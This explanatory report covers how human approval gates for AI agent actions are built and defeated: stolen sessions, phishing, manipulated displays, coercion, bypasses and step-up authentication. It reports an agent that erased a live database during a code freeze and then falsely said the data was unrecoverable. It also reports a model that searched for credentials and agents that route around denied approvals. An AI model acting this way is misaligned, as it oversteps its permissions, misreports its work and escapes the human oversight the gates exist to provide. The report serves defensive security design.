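# Stolen credentials and coerced approvers: protecting human authorization of AI actions

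## What a human approval of an AI action is, and how it can be defeated

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out on other systems. Companies use agents to process invoices, edit code, answer customers and maintain servers. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists an agent's usual parts as a model that interprets the situation and decides what to do, tools, outside data, memory and a planning procedure. The tools matter most for security because an agent with access to a company's bank account can pay the wrong firm if it misreads an invoice, whereas a chatbot would only produce incorrect text.

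Many operators therefore let an agent take small actions alone and require a person's consent for large ones. An authorization gate is a check that blocks an AI system's action until the gate has verified approval from a required person, called the approver. Such gates are common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in production as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent is running.

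A gate also gives thieves a target. Suppose a company's agent handles its invoices and asks to pay $500,000 to a new supplier, and the gate holds the payment until the finance director approves it. A thief who can obtain that approval, or make it unnecessary, can steal the money without breaking into the bank.

### Which actions wait for a person

Operators mostly sort actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone could undo it. The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* sets a baseline in which the agent reads data freely, needs one reviewer for low-risk changes, and needs stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build* puts more weight on reversibility. It lets an agent edit a local working copy on its own, but requires a person to approve the exact content of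 an email or a software release, and two people or an emergency procedure to delete data. Under either scheme, the $500,000 payment would wait for a person's approval.

It is not always obvious which actions should need approval. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing on which, by default, the agent can edit files in the user's project directories without asking but must ask before it writes anywhere else in the user's home directory. It must ask because some of those other files hold the agent's own permission settings, so a harmless-looking edit could turn off the approval requirement. For a similar reason, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. AWS adds that this classification should follow fixed rules, because a language model that reads the same untrusted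 documents as the agent could pick up the same planted instructions and mark a dangerous request as low-risk.

Holding every action for approval would weaken review, because people who face hundreds of prompts stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and the user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, it might show a short command to run a setup script but not what the script would do. These failures required no attacker, though reports of damage cannot show how often approvals work.

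An instruction alone cannot block an agent's action. In July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform erased a live database during a declared code freeze, in a case that UT Austin uses for teaching. The user had repeatedly told the agent about the freeze, but the agent had working credentials for the live system and no code blocked it from using them. The agent then falsely reported that nobody could restore the data.

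### The seven steps of a gate

A full gate works in this order, here with the $500,000 payment:

1. Request. The agent submits the action with its details: the amount, the supplier's name and the account number.
2. Display. The gate shows those details to the finance director.
3. Decision. The director approves or refuses.
4. Authentication. The gate checks that the person answering is the director. It does so by asking for a credential, which is anything a system accepts as proof of identity, such as a password, a token or a cryptographic key.
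5. Signature. The director's device produces a cryptographic signature over the approval.
6. Verification. The gate checks that the signature is valid, that it covers this payment, and that nobody has used the approval before.
7. Execution. The gate releases the payment.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a gate of this kind. Their agent sends its proposed action to a gateway on a separate machine. The gateway turns the action into a standard description, stores it, and gives the agent only a reference number. The approver opens a page that the gateway serves directly to their phone, reads a card generated from the stored description, and unlocks a passkey, a key pair for login and approval under the WebAuthn standard. Unlocking the passkey both authenticates the approver and signs the approval. The gateway verifies the result, marks the approval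 as used, and executes the action in the stored description. If the agent later submits different details, the gateway executes nothing.

Many approval gates leave out steps. In one pattern AWS recommends, a workflow pauses and issues a token, an approval application shows the request to a reviewer, and the application returns the token with a yes or no on the reviewer's behalf. The reviewer signs nothing, the application holds the credentials that release the action, and the evidence is a log entry with the reviewer's identity and the time. If nobody answers before a deadline, the usual fallback is to block the action. Kodathala and colleagues also audited ten software frameworks for building agents and, by their reading of the programming interfaces, found none that produces a signed approval record an outside party could check.

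*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who or what is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether policy and delegated authority allow that particular action. An approval gate can correctly identify the finance director and still release a payment that the director never meant to allow.

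### What a digital signature proves

A digital signature depends on two matching keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer may publish. In the procedure described in NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), software condenses the data into a short digest with a hash function, then uses the private key to turn the digest into a signature. Anyone who has the data, the signature and the public key can check that they match. If someone changes one digit of the supplier's account number after signing, the check fails. NIST presents a valid signature as evidence of the signer's identity, but adds that the security of the whole system depends on keeping the private key secret. A valid signature shows that a certain key was used on certain data, but because the check uses only the data, the signature and the public key, it can't show who was holding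 the device, what its screen displayed, or whether someone was threatening its owner.

### Four ways to defeat the gate

The attacker may be an outsider, an insider or the agent itself. Outsiders often get in through a minor component. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario in which a criminal compromises a low-risk tool connected to a procurement agent, gains the agent's wide powers, and uses them to approve payments. Insiders already know the approval rules, and may administer the gate or be approvers themselves. The agent can become an attacker through prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in an email or web page it reads, or because its own pursuit of a task goes wrong. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) cites early versions of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, which used a tool meant only for editing files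 to run arbitrary commands, and searched the computer's process data for credentials.

Any of these attackers can use the approver's credentials. Authentication then fails because the gate accepts the attacker as the finance director. To take the $500,000, the attacker needs a credential the gate accepts: a password with its code, control of the device that holds the director's key, or a session token (data issued after login that lets its holder act as the user without logging in again). The attacker also needs a payment request to approve. A false invoice that the agent processes as genuine can produce one. The director need not be involved. Afterwards, the record shows the director's name and, where the gate uses signatures, a valid signature. Only evidence from outside the gate, such as the director's denial, contradicts the record.

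An attacker who cannot get the director's credentials can instead change what the director sees. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to save a bank transfer as a draft. The only button on the page is labeled "Save draft", but hidden fields behind it send 5,000 to a stranger's account. The paper points out that a confirmation prompt built from the label matches the user's request, so a careful user approves it. The display step has failed, but everything after it works as designed. To steal the $500,000, the attacker needs to influence the text or the screen that the director relies on, so that the real supplier's name appears in front of the attacker's account number. Thieves used a false display against the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025, with no AI agent involved. The record again looks valid, and the director will confirm having approved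 a payment. An investigator may find the difference by comparing the signed details with the director's memory, but only if the signature covered those details.

An attacker who coerces the director controls the decision itself. This takes leverage, such as a threat of violence or blackmail, and a request waiting in the queue, but no technical skill. The resulting record is valid and accurate because the right person, on the right device, approved the payment shown on the screen. Better keys and clearer screens therefore don't prevent coercion. Research on gates mostly sets this case aside. Kodathala and colleagues exclude anyone who knowingly approves a harmful action that the screen displays truthfully, and so exclude a coerced director. Breckenridge and colleagues count a request as approved once the human has seen it and performed the physical act of approving, so a forced approval counts.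 Their proofs even let the attacker choose which requests the human accepts.

The last way to defeat an approval is to bypass the gate. The money moves although nobody approved that payment, so the failure lies in verification or execution. The attacker needs a second route to the money. The agent may hold a login for the bank's website as well as its access through the gate. The attacker may also split the sum into five payments of $100,000 if the gate only holds larger ones, or change the account number after the director has approved the payment and before it runs. Breckenridge and colleagues showed in experiments that planted text can lead agents built on many current models to bypass approval gates in ordinary products. The remedy is complete mediation, which means that the system must check every attempt at access, whatever route it takes. The principle goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's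 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*.

A bypass is often the easiest of the four to discover, because anyone who compares the bank statement with the approval records can find a payment that has no approval. If the attacker altered the payment after approval, the company still has a valid approval, but for a different account. In the procurement scenario, the audit logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted agent's identity.

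### Single points of failure and independence

A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone defeats the whole defence. The approval application in the AWS pattern can become one, because whoever controls it can report an approval that no reviewer gave. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend overlapping layers of defence, but extra checks add little if the same attack defeats them all. Kodathala and colleagues observe that if a person types a password and a one-time code into the same fraudulent page, the thief behind the page gets both.

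An approval must be independent of the system that requests it, so that controlling that system does not give an attacker control of the approval. Independence depends more on where a check takes place than on what kind of check it is. A passkey stored on the agent's own machine adds no independence, and neither does a code generator whose secret the agent can read. If a director approves the $500,000 payment on the laptop where the agent runs, the approval offers little protection once the agent has taken over the laptop.

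Breckenridge and colleagues consider a human, a service that must decide whether to act, and a computer that carries every message between them and that the agent controls completely. They prove that in this setting no procedure can both accept every honest approval and reject every false one. The human follows a known procedure and starts with no secret that the agent lacks. The agent also reads everything the human receives, so it can work out what the human would send when approving and send it itself. A password agreed in advance would only postpone the problem, since the agent reads it the first time the human types it.

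According to the theorem, a secure approval procedure exists if and only if a trusted device or other party outside the agent's control has a protected link to both the human and the service. The device must either show the human something that the agent cannot read, such as a code on its own screen, or receive something from the human that the agent cannot forge, such as a press of its own button. It must also either receive messages from the service that the agent cannot read or send the service messages that the agent cannot forge. The proof assumes that the agent cannot physically press the button and that the service executes exactly the approved action. It does not establish that the human understands the request, and a director with an independent device can still misread a payment or approve it under threat.

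## How approvers' credentials and sessions are stolen

How often the gate checks identity determines what a thief must steal to approve the $500,000 payment as the finance director. Some approval applications have the director log in once and then accept every click from that browser for the rest of the day. Others require a new code or signature for each payment. A thief often gets the director's open session but no way to log in again, and the session alone is enough only in the first kind of application.

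### Phishing pages that relay a login

Companies introduced one-time codes, the short numbers that a phone app or text message supplies at login, so that a stolen password would no longer be enough. A code often expires within a minute, so it is useless to a thief who collects it on a fake page and reads it an hour later. In relay phishing, the thief avoids this problem by using the code as soon as the victim enters it.

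The director follows a link in a fake email to a server that the thief controls. This server, the relay, fetches the real login page and displays it under a slightly different web address. When the director types the password, the relay immediately passes it to the real site. The relay then displays the site's request for a code and passes on the code that the director types. The site accepts the login and returns a session token to the relay, because the relay is the computer that logged in. The director may notice nothing, since the relay can keep displaying pages from the real site.

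The thief now has a password that works until the director changes it and a session token that works until the site ends the session. The code has been used and no longer works. A bank may end a session after a few idle minutes, while an email provider may leave one open for weeks. With the token, the thief can approve the payment at any gate that relies on the earlier login. If the gate asks for another code before it releases a large sum, the thief has to deceive the director again, which the relay can attempt by showing a fake notice that the session has expired. Thieves can also get past codes by taking over a phone number or by sending login prompts until the approver gives in. A passkey resists the relay because the browser will use it only at the web address where the director registered it.

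### Malware that copies session tokens

A web server handles each request separately, so after a login it needs a way to recognize the user. It gives the browser a session token, usually in a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser attaches to every later request. The server uses the token to find the user's account and carries out the request, normally without checking who presented the token.

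A strong login doesn't protect against a stolen token, because later requests don't depend on how the user logged in. If the director logs in at eight o'clock and a thief copies the token at nine, the thief gets the same access whether the director used a weak password or a security key that no one could have copied.

Infostealers are malicious programs that collect the data saved in a browser and send it to their operator. They often arrive inside pirated software or a fake update. According to SpyCloud, a company that sells monitoring of stolen data, thieves who capture a password usually capture session cookies and application tokens with it. SpyCloud also counted 5.3 billion pairs of usernames and passwords circulating in criminal sources in a year. That count doesn't include stolen sessions, and it doesn't measure how many of the pairs still opened an account.

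After an infection, the thief holds a token for every site where the director was logged in, and each token works until it expires or someone revokes it. Changing the password does not always end sessions already open. In the AWS pattern, where an approval application reports the reviewer's yes or no, a copied session for that application is enough to release the payment. A copied session would not be enough at the gateway Kodathala and colleagues built, which requires a new passkey signature for each action. Malware that stays on the computer is harder to stop, since it can click inside the director's own browser without copying anything.

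### Logins that admit the thief's device

Streaming services let people log in on a television without typing a password on it. The television shows a short code, and the owner opens the service's website on a phone, logs in and enters the code. The service then issues tokens to the television. Business software also offers this login method, called the device authorization flow, for equipment such as meeting-room screens.

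A thief can start such a login on their own computer and send the resulting code to the director with a pretext, such as an invitation to an online meeting. The director opens the genuine website, logs in and enters the code, and the service issues tokens to the thief's computer. Checking the web address or using a passkey doesn't prevent this, because the director is on the real site throughout. The main warning is a prompt to confirm that the user meant to sign in on another device.

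The thief gets an access token, which commonly lasts about an hour, but never learns the password. The thief often also gets a refresh token, which can be exchanged for new access tokens for days or months. These tokens work only for the services that the director's consent covered. The thief can use them to get through the gate if the approval application accepts them as the director's login. A thief who can open only the director's mailbox can still approve actions if the gate emails approval links and accepts a click from anyone who has the link.

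Attackers have used a similar method by telephone. FIR Risk's *The Responder's Report*, which summarizes investigations by the security firm Mandiant, describes a group that phoned company employees during the first half of 2025 and persuaded them to hand over credentials and authorize attacker-controlled versions of legitimate business applications. The companies later received extortion demands over stolen data.

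An operator can switch off the device authorization flow for approvers, who seldom need it. A caller can still persuade an employee to connect a new application, so the operator also has to let only administrators connect them, although a caller can deceive an administrator in the same way.

### Tokens held by connected applications: the Salesloft Drift case

Some of the tokens that give access to a company's data are on other companies' servers. When an administrator connects an outside application to the company's customer database, the database provider issues tokens to that application, usually under OAuth, a standard for delegating access. The application's maker stores the tokens and uses them from then on without anyone logging in.

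Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, worked this way. Many of its customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their sales and support records. In August 2025 a thief obtained Drift's tokens and used them to enter those customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. The outlet also reported that the thief took both access and refresh tokens.

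*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account. The thief was active from at least August 8 to at least August 18. They first counted the records in each Salesforce account, then exported large volumes of them and searched them for further secrets, including Amazon cloud keys, passwords and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. The researchers judged that the main purpose was to collect credentials. The thief deleted the query jobs afterwards, but the logs survived.

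Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce on August 20, twelve days after the first known access. When Google published its findings on August 26, Salesloft maintained that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Google withdrew that reassurance two days later, because the thief had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised.

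The weak point was one supplier that held working tokens for hundreds of companies, so the strength of the customers' own logins made no difference. Larsen and colleagues found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform and describe no manipulation of the AI model behind Drift.

The thief in this case stole data and is not reported to have approved anything. Tokens like Drift's could still help someone get past an approval gate. If an operator lets a chat integration collect approvals, whoever holds the integration's tokens may be able to submit approvals. Someone with a token that can edit supplier records could change the bank account number before the payment request reaches the director. The thief also queried active users' names, job titles, departments and phone numbers, which is roughly what someone would need to work out who approves payments.

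### What the theft statistics count

The best-known yearly count of breaches is the Data Breach Investigations Report from the telecommunications company Verizon. The 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). In that period, 31% of breaches began with the exploitation of a software flaw, which overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years (Verizon, 2026). Stolen credentials accounted for 13% (TechRadar, *Forget stolen passwords*, 2026).

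That 13% understates the problem. According to Passwork, a software vendor, it counts only the first recorded step of a breach, and Verizon found credential abuse at some stage in 39% of breaches. A thief who enters through a software flaw and then copies the director's session would appear only in the larger figure. Both figures also cover only breaches. According to ASIS International's summary of the 2025 edition, a breach requires confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorized party, while an incident is any event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information. A fraudulent approval that moved money without a confirmed disclosure of data would be an incident but not a breach.

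*M-Trends 2026* (2026), from Google-owned Mandiant, draws on more than 500,000 hours of the firm's investigations in 2025. Attackers first got in through software exploits in 32% of the intrusions, according to SecurityWeek, followed by voice phishing at 11%, an earlier compromise at 10%, stolen credentials at 9% and email phishing at 6%. Among compromises of cloud systems, voice phishing was the most common at 23% (Google, 2026). These categories overlap because callers often want a password or a token, so credential theft was involved in more than 9% of cases. The sample also leans towards intrusions serious enough to need outside investigators.

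The two sets of figures support the conclusion that credential theft remains common, even though it is no longer the most frequent way attackers get in. They don't show how often thieves use stolen credentials to approve something, and they don't count approvals of AI actions separately.

### AI agents that harvest credentials

Both reports describe 2025, a year in which Mandiant did not think AI directly caused breaches. But Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of September 2026, which covers the second quarter of that year, reported a case in which attackers completed "an agent-enabled mass credential harvesting campaign in under six hours," as quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*.

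ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes an attacker, apparently motivated by money, who broke into an organization's cloud systems. The attacker then used an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of prewritten instructions to create a group of agents. The agents scanned other organizations' systems for weaknesses, fixed their own errors and changed the network addresses they worked from. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's cloud systems. They compromised thousands of third-party credentials within six hours, including the time spent planning and building the operation.

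A person still chose the aim and supplied the instructions. In the same report, Google said it had not observed fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). That may soon change. Google said in the subtitle of the next edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on November 16, that agentic threat activity had crossed "a significant threshold". The report describes attackers as increasingly deploying autonomous multi-agent frameworks.

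The agents in the six-hour case harvested credentials by scanning systems, and no account of it mentions a deceived approver or a forged approval. The speed still matters for approval gates, because revoking the Drift tokens took twelve days from the first known access, and a six-hour campaign could finish many times in that period.

Criminals also look for credentials where AI agents work. A group that Google tracks as TeamPCP spreads credential-stealing programs through public software libraries. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that one of these programs, DUSTMAKER, also poisons the workspaces of AI coding assistants. It places files in the assistants' hidden project folders, where, according to SiliconANGLE, they pass for ordinary clutter. If an agent's login to the company bank account is saved on a developer's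 laptop, a program like this may find it.

### Short-lived tokens

The simplest defence is to make tokens expire sooner. Larsen and colleagues recommended session timeouts to Drift's customers for this reason. If the director's session lasts ten minutes instead of ten days, a stolen token will probably have expired by the time a thief buys it on a criminal market.

Short sessions don't stop a thief who acts immediately, because even ten minutes is long enough to approve a payment that is already waiting. Mandiant's measurements show how quickly intruders can act. The median time between a first intrusion and the handover of access to a second criminal group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to SecurityWeek. Many of the fastest handovers were probably automatic, with the first group's tools installing the second group's malware directly.

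Refresh tokens weaken the defence further, because a thief who has one can keep obtaining new access tokens. Some services therefore replace the refresh token at each use and cancel the whole series if anyone presents an old one. This exposes a theft once both the thief and the genuine application have tried to use the same token, but it doesn't undo what the thief did before then.

### Tokens tied to a device key

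A stronger approach makes a copied token useless on any other computer. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an extension of OAuth, does this for applications. The application creates a key pair and proves to the service that it holds the private key. The service then puts a digest of the public key into the token. With every later request, the application sends the token and a small signed statement containing the request's web address, the time, a unique number and a digest of the token. The service checks the signature against the public key identified in the token. A thief who has copied only the token cannot produce this signature.

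Device-bound sessions apply the same idea to browser logins. At login the browser creates a key pair, preferably inside the computer's security chip, and registers the public key with the site. The site issues cookies that expire after a few minutes and renews them only when the browser signs a new challenge. A copied cookie soon stops working, and the thief cannot renew it from another device.

If an application keeps its private key in an ordinary file next to its tokens, a thief who breaks in takes both. If Salesforce had required DPoP and Drift had kept its keys in separate hardware, copied tokens alone would not have opened the customers' accounts. But an intruder who controlled Drift's running servers could still have made the hardware sign requests. Malware on the director's laptop can likewise use the key without copying it for as long as the malware remains there.

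Token binding also does little against a thief whose computer takes part in the login. In relay phishing, the relay is the computer that logs in, so it can register its own key with the site. In device-authorization phishing, the service issues the tokens to the thief's computer and binds them to a key held there. Preventing relay phishing requires a login method tied to the genuine web address, while preventing device-authorization phishing requires restrictions on the flow itself.

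DPoP also does not protect the details of a payment. The signed statement covers the address the application sends the request to, but not the amount or account number in the request.

### Keeping credentials away from the agent

An agent that never receives a credential cannot leak it, even if it follows planted instructions to do so. An operator can keep credentials from the agent by putting a broker, a separate service that holds them, between the agent and the systems it uses. When the agent needs access to a mailbox, the user logs in on the mail provider's page, using a device the agent does not control, and the provider sends an access token to the broker. The agent then requests a specific operation from the broker, such as fetching the messages from one supplier. The broker checks the request against its rules, attaches the token, sends the request to the provider, and returns only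 the result to the agent.

The separation has to be strong enough to withstand an agent that looks for a way around it. A broker that runs under the same user account as the agent offers weak protection against a search for credentials like the one Claude Mythos Preview carried out. Running the agent inside the director's browser is worse still, because the agent can act in every open session without seeing a token.

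A broker does not stop an agent from misusing the access it has. If the rules let the agent pay suppliers, an agent misled by a false invoice can request a payment to the thief, and the broker will attach a valid credential to the request. The broker also holds many credentials in one place, as Drift did, so an operator has to protect it accordingly and give each token only the permissions its task needs. The director's approval credentials should not be in the broker, because storing them there would mean the approval was no longer independent of the system that requests it.

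## Step-up authentication: asking for fresh proof before a risky action

A thief who copies the finance director's session can approve payments for as long as the gate relies on that morning's login. Step-up authentication requires a user who is already logged in to give newer or stronger proof of identity before a risky action. For example, many banking apps show a balance without another check but require a fingerprint before a transfer.

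### The standard exchange

*OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023), usually called RFC 9470, sets out a standard way for online services to make this demand. In the $500,000 example, three programs take part: the approval application the director uses, the payment service that releases the money, and the company's login server, which issues access tokens. The application already holds a token from the director's password login at 8:00.

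At 14:00 the director clicks "approve", and the application sends the approval to the payment service with that token. The service finds that the login is six hours old and used only a password. It refuses, and its reply names what it needs (the values here are invented):

```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  error="insufficient_user_authentication",
  error_description="Log in again with a security key",
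  acr_values="security-key",
  max_age="300"
```

The `max_age` value is the maximum number of seconds allowed since the user last answered a login prompt. The `acr_values` field lists the login methods the service accepts, in order of preference. RFC 9470 doesn't rank login methods by strength, so the meaning of a name such as "security-key" depends on what the two servers have agreed.

The application now opens the login server's page in the director's browser and passes on both requirements:

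```
GET /authorize?client_id=approval-app&response_type=code
    &scope=payments&acr_values=security-key&max_age=300
```

The director touches a security key at 14:01, and the login server issues a new token with these contents, among others:

```
{ "sub": "finance-director",
  "scope": "payments",
  "auth_time": 1796306460,
  "acr": "security-key",
  "exp": 1796306760 }
```

The `auth_time` is 14:01, stored as seconds since the start of 1970, and the token expires five minutes later. The application sends the approval again with the new token. The payment service checks that the token is valid, that `acr` matches a kind of login it asked for, and that no more than 300 seconds have passed since `auth_time`. Then it accepts the approval.

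The login time stays the same when an application renews its token, so a thief with a stolen refresh token can't make the director's login look recent. If the director can't produce the security key, the login server should return an error. Otherwise the application could keep fetching tokens like the one the payment service has already rejected.

The challenge can help an attacker. Bertocci and Campbell warn that a service that demands a stronger login from only some users may reveal whom to target with phishing. They also note that a malicious service could abuse the mechanism to trigger login prompts.

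### When an agent makes the request

In a browser, the challenge appears on the screen of the person who has to answer it. When an agent requests the payment, the challenge goes to the agent's client, the program that connects the model to outside tools. The client has to recognize the challenge and get it to the director, who may be in a meeting. It also has to hold the task and resume it after the director answers.

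WorkOS's *Step-up authentication for AI agents* (2026) reports that most clients handle the login request when they first connect to a service, but very few handle a demand for a new login mid-session. The rest pass the refusal to the model as an ordinary error, and the model tries something else. WorkOS sells login software, so it has a commercial interest here, but its account fits what others describe. A user of the coding tool Cursor complained in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026) that even a missing permission forced a full logout. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, observes that agents are designed to look for other ways to proceed after someone denies a request. An agent that also has a login for the bank's website might use that instead.

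Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose current version dates from July 28, 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes a "Step-Up Authorization Flow", but it covers only permissions, which OAuth calls scopes. If a token lacks the scope for an action, the server returns the error `insufficient_scope`. The client then requests a token with both the old scopes and the missing ones, and retries no more than a few times. The chapter does not list RFC 9470 among its standards.

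WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) gives the example of an agent that calls a tool to delete a production database. The user granted administrator rights three hours earlier, so the token has the right scope and the deletion succeeds. The server has no standard way to check whether the user is still there. WorkOS also warns against using the scope flow as a substitute, since it would give the agent more power just when there was reason to suspect that nobody was watching. Long tasks make the problem worse. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that agents' tasks can run for a long time and need new privileges along the way, and by then the login behind the token may be days old.

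An MCP server can still send the director to a login page. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes a mode in which the server supplies a web address. The client must show the full address, get the user's consent, and open the page in a way that lets neither the client nor the model see what the user does there. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) explains how the tool call waits meanwhile. Applied to the payment, the procedure would run like this:

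1. The agent calls the payment tool.
2. The server replies that it needs input. It sends the address of an approval page and a block of data recording the state of the request. The call ends here, so no connection stays open while the director is away.
3. The director opens the page, logs in again and decides.
4. The client repeats the original call and returns the block of data unchanged.
5. The server checks whether the director approved, then pays, refuses or asks again.

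An "accept" from the client means only that the user agreed to open the page. If the server treats it as approval of the payment, a compromised client can approve its own requests. The block of data also passes through the client, so the server has to protect it cryptographically against changes. The specification recommends including the user's identity, a short expiry and a digest of the request, but these don't stop someone from using the same block twice. If an approval should work only once, the server itself must record which approvals have been used.

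The server must also check who opened the link. In the specification's example, Alice starts a request and tricks Bob into opening her link. Bob logs in, believing the request is his own, and Alice's session gains access to his account. The specification also forbids servers from using this mode to authorize users for themselves. WorkOS thinks that asking an already authorized user to confirm an action is different, but admits that the specification doesn't define the boundary between the two.

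WorkOS's own example puts the link in the tool's ordinary text reply, so it also works with clients that don't support the newer mode. The reply also includes an instruction not to retry automatically, since some models otherwise repeat the call until they reach a limit. The approval page checks the age of the login when it opens and again when the user clicks, because the user may leave the page open for a long time. The approval works once, only for the details shown, and expires five minutes after the agent's request. That suits a user who is sitting with the agent, but a director who comes back after an hour would find the request expired.

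### Deciding when to ask

RFC 9470 leaves it to each service to decide which requests need a fresh login. Besides an action's cost and whether anyone can undo it, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests considering whether it affects outside systems or other people, how sure the agent is of the user's intent, and whether the agent has done it before in that context. The agent's confidence is little help against fraud, because an agent deceived by a false invoice may be entirely confident. Checking whether the action is new helps more, since a thief usually needs to send the money to a new account. AWS adds signals about the request, such as its frequency, time of day and source location.

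How recently the user must have logged in can also vary by action. In WorkOS's example, a user who logged in within the last two minutes can grant someone administrator access, but must log in again each time before deleting an environment and all its data.

Here is an invented policy for the invoice agent. The payment service asks for a fresh login when any of these is true:

- The payment is above $10,000.
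- The recipient's account is new or has changed in the last 30 days.
- The action permanently deletes data.
- The payment would bring the total paid without a prompt in the last 24 hours above $25,000.

On a Monday morning, with that total at zero, the agent pays $4,000 and $7,000 to regular suppliers. It then requests $2,500 for one new supplier and $500,000 for another. In the afternoon, a dishonest employee at a regular supplier sends five false invoices for $9,000 each within twenty minutes. Later the agent pays a genuine $3,000 bill to a regular supplier and asks to delete a year of old invoices. That makes eleven requests, with payments worth $561,500.

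The first false invoice goes through and brings the total to $20,000. The second would bring it to $29,000, so the service asks the director, and it does the same for the other three. The table shows what each rule adds.

| Rules in force | Prompts | Value paid without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Payments above $10,000 | 1 | $61,500 |
| Also new recipients and deletions | 3 | $59,000 |
| Also the 24-hour total | 7 | $23,000 |
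| Same rules, with the held invoices grouped | 4 | $23,000 |
| Every request | 11 | $0 |

Most of the improvement comes from the 24-hour total, which shows the director $36,000 of the $45,000 fraud. It also adds four prompts. The service can avoid most of these by holding the four invoices for half an hour and presenting them as one request for $36,000, which makes the pattern easier to see too.

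The policy still lets a thief take up to $25,000 a day without a prompt. If genuine payments used none of that allowance, a thief could take $500,000 in twenty days, so the payment service also needs a limit over a longer period, such as a monthly total for each supplier. The service must also keep one total for all agents, because four agents with separate totals would raise the daily allowance to $100,000.

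Some harm comes from a combination of steps and can't be measured by adding up sums of money. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted. Hossain and colleagues built software to catch such cases by recording which data went into each file. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations in their tests.

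### How many prompts people can take

More rules catch more fraud only if the director keeps reading the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the loss of attention from too many prompts approval fatigue. However, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) argues for confirmations during a task as well as at the end, because an error caught late can take a long time to find and force the user to redo the work. That argument concerns an agent's mistakes, but it applies even more strongly to an irreversible payment.

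The largest measurement comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of this coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably harmless. To test attention directly, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

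The decline is consistent with habituation, though general tiredness could also explain it. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it was replacing these prompts with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, 13.6% is so low that routine prompts look like a poor defence for coding work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

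Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Let the Agent Do It?* concludes that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so an operator shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as evidence that an action needs no prompt.

Asking people less often doesn't automatically make them more careful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. One group decided on every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and referred ten to the user, including all seven excessive ones. The third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds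 of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never".

| Who decided | Average prompts | Excessive actions approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|
| User, every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| Model first, then user | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| User's own rules, then user | 10.9 | 66.8% |

The rule-writers saw fewer prompts than the people who decided on everything, yet they approved far more of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. The two groups aren't perfectly comparable, because the rule-writers saw a prompt only where their own rule was "ask", and Yan assigned some late recruits to this group without randomizing. The sessions also averaged about 11 minutes, too short to measure the habituation that Anthropic found after 50 prompts.

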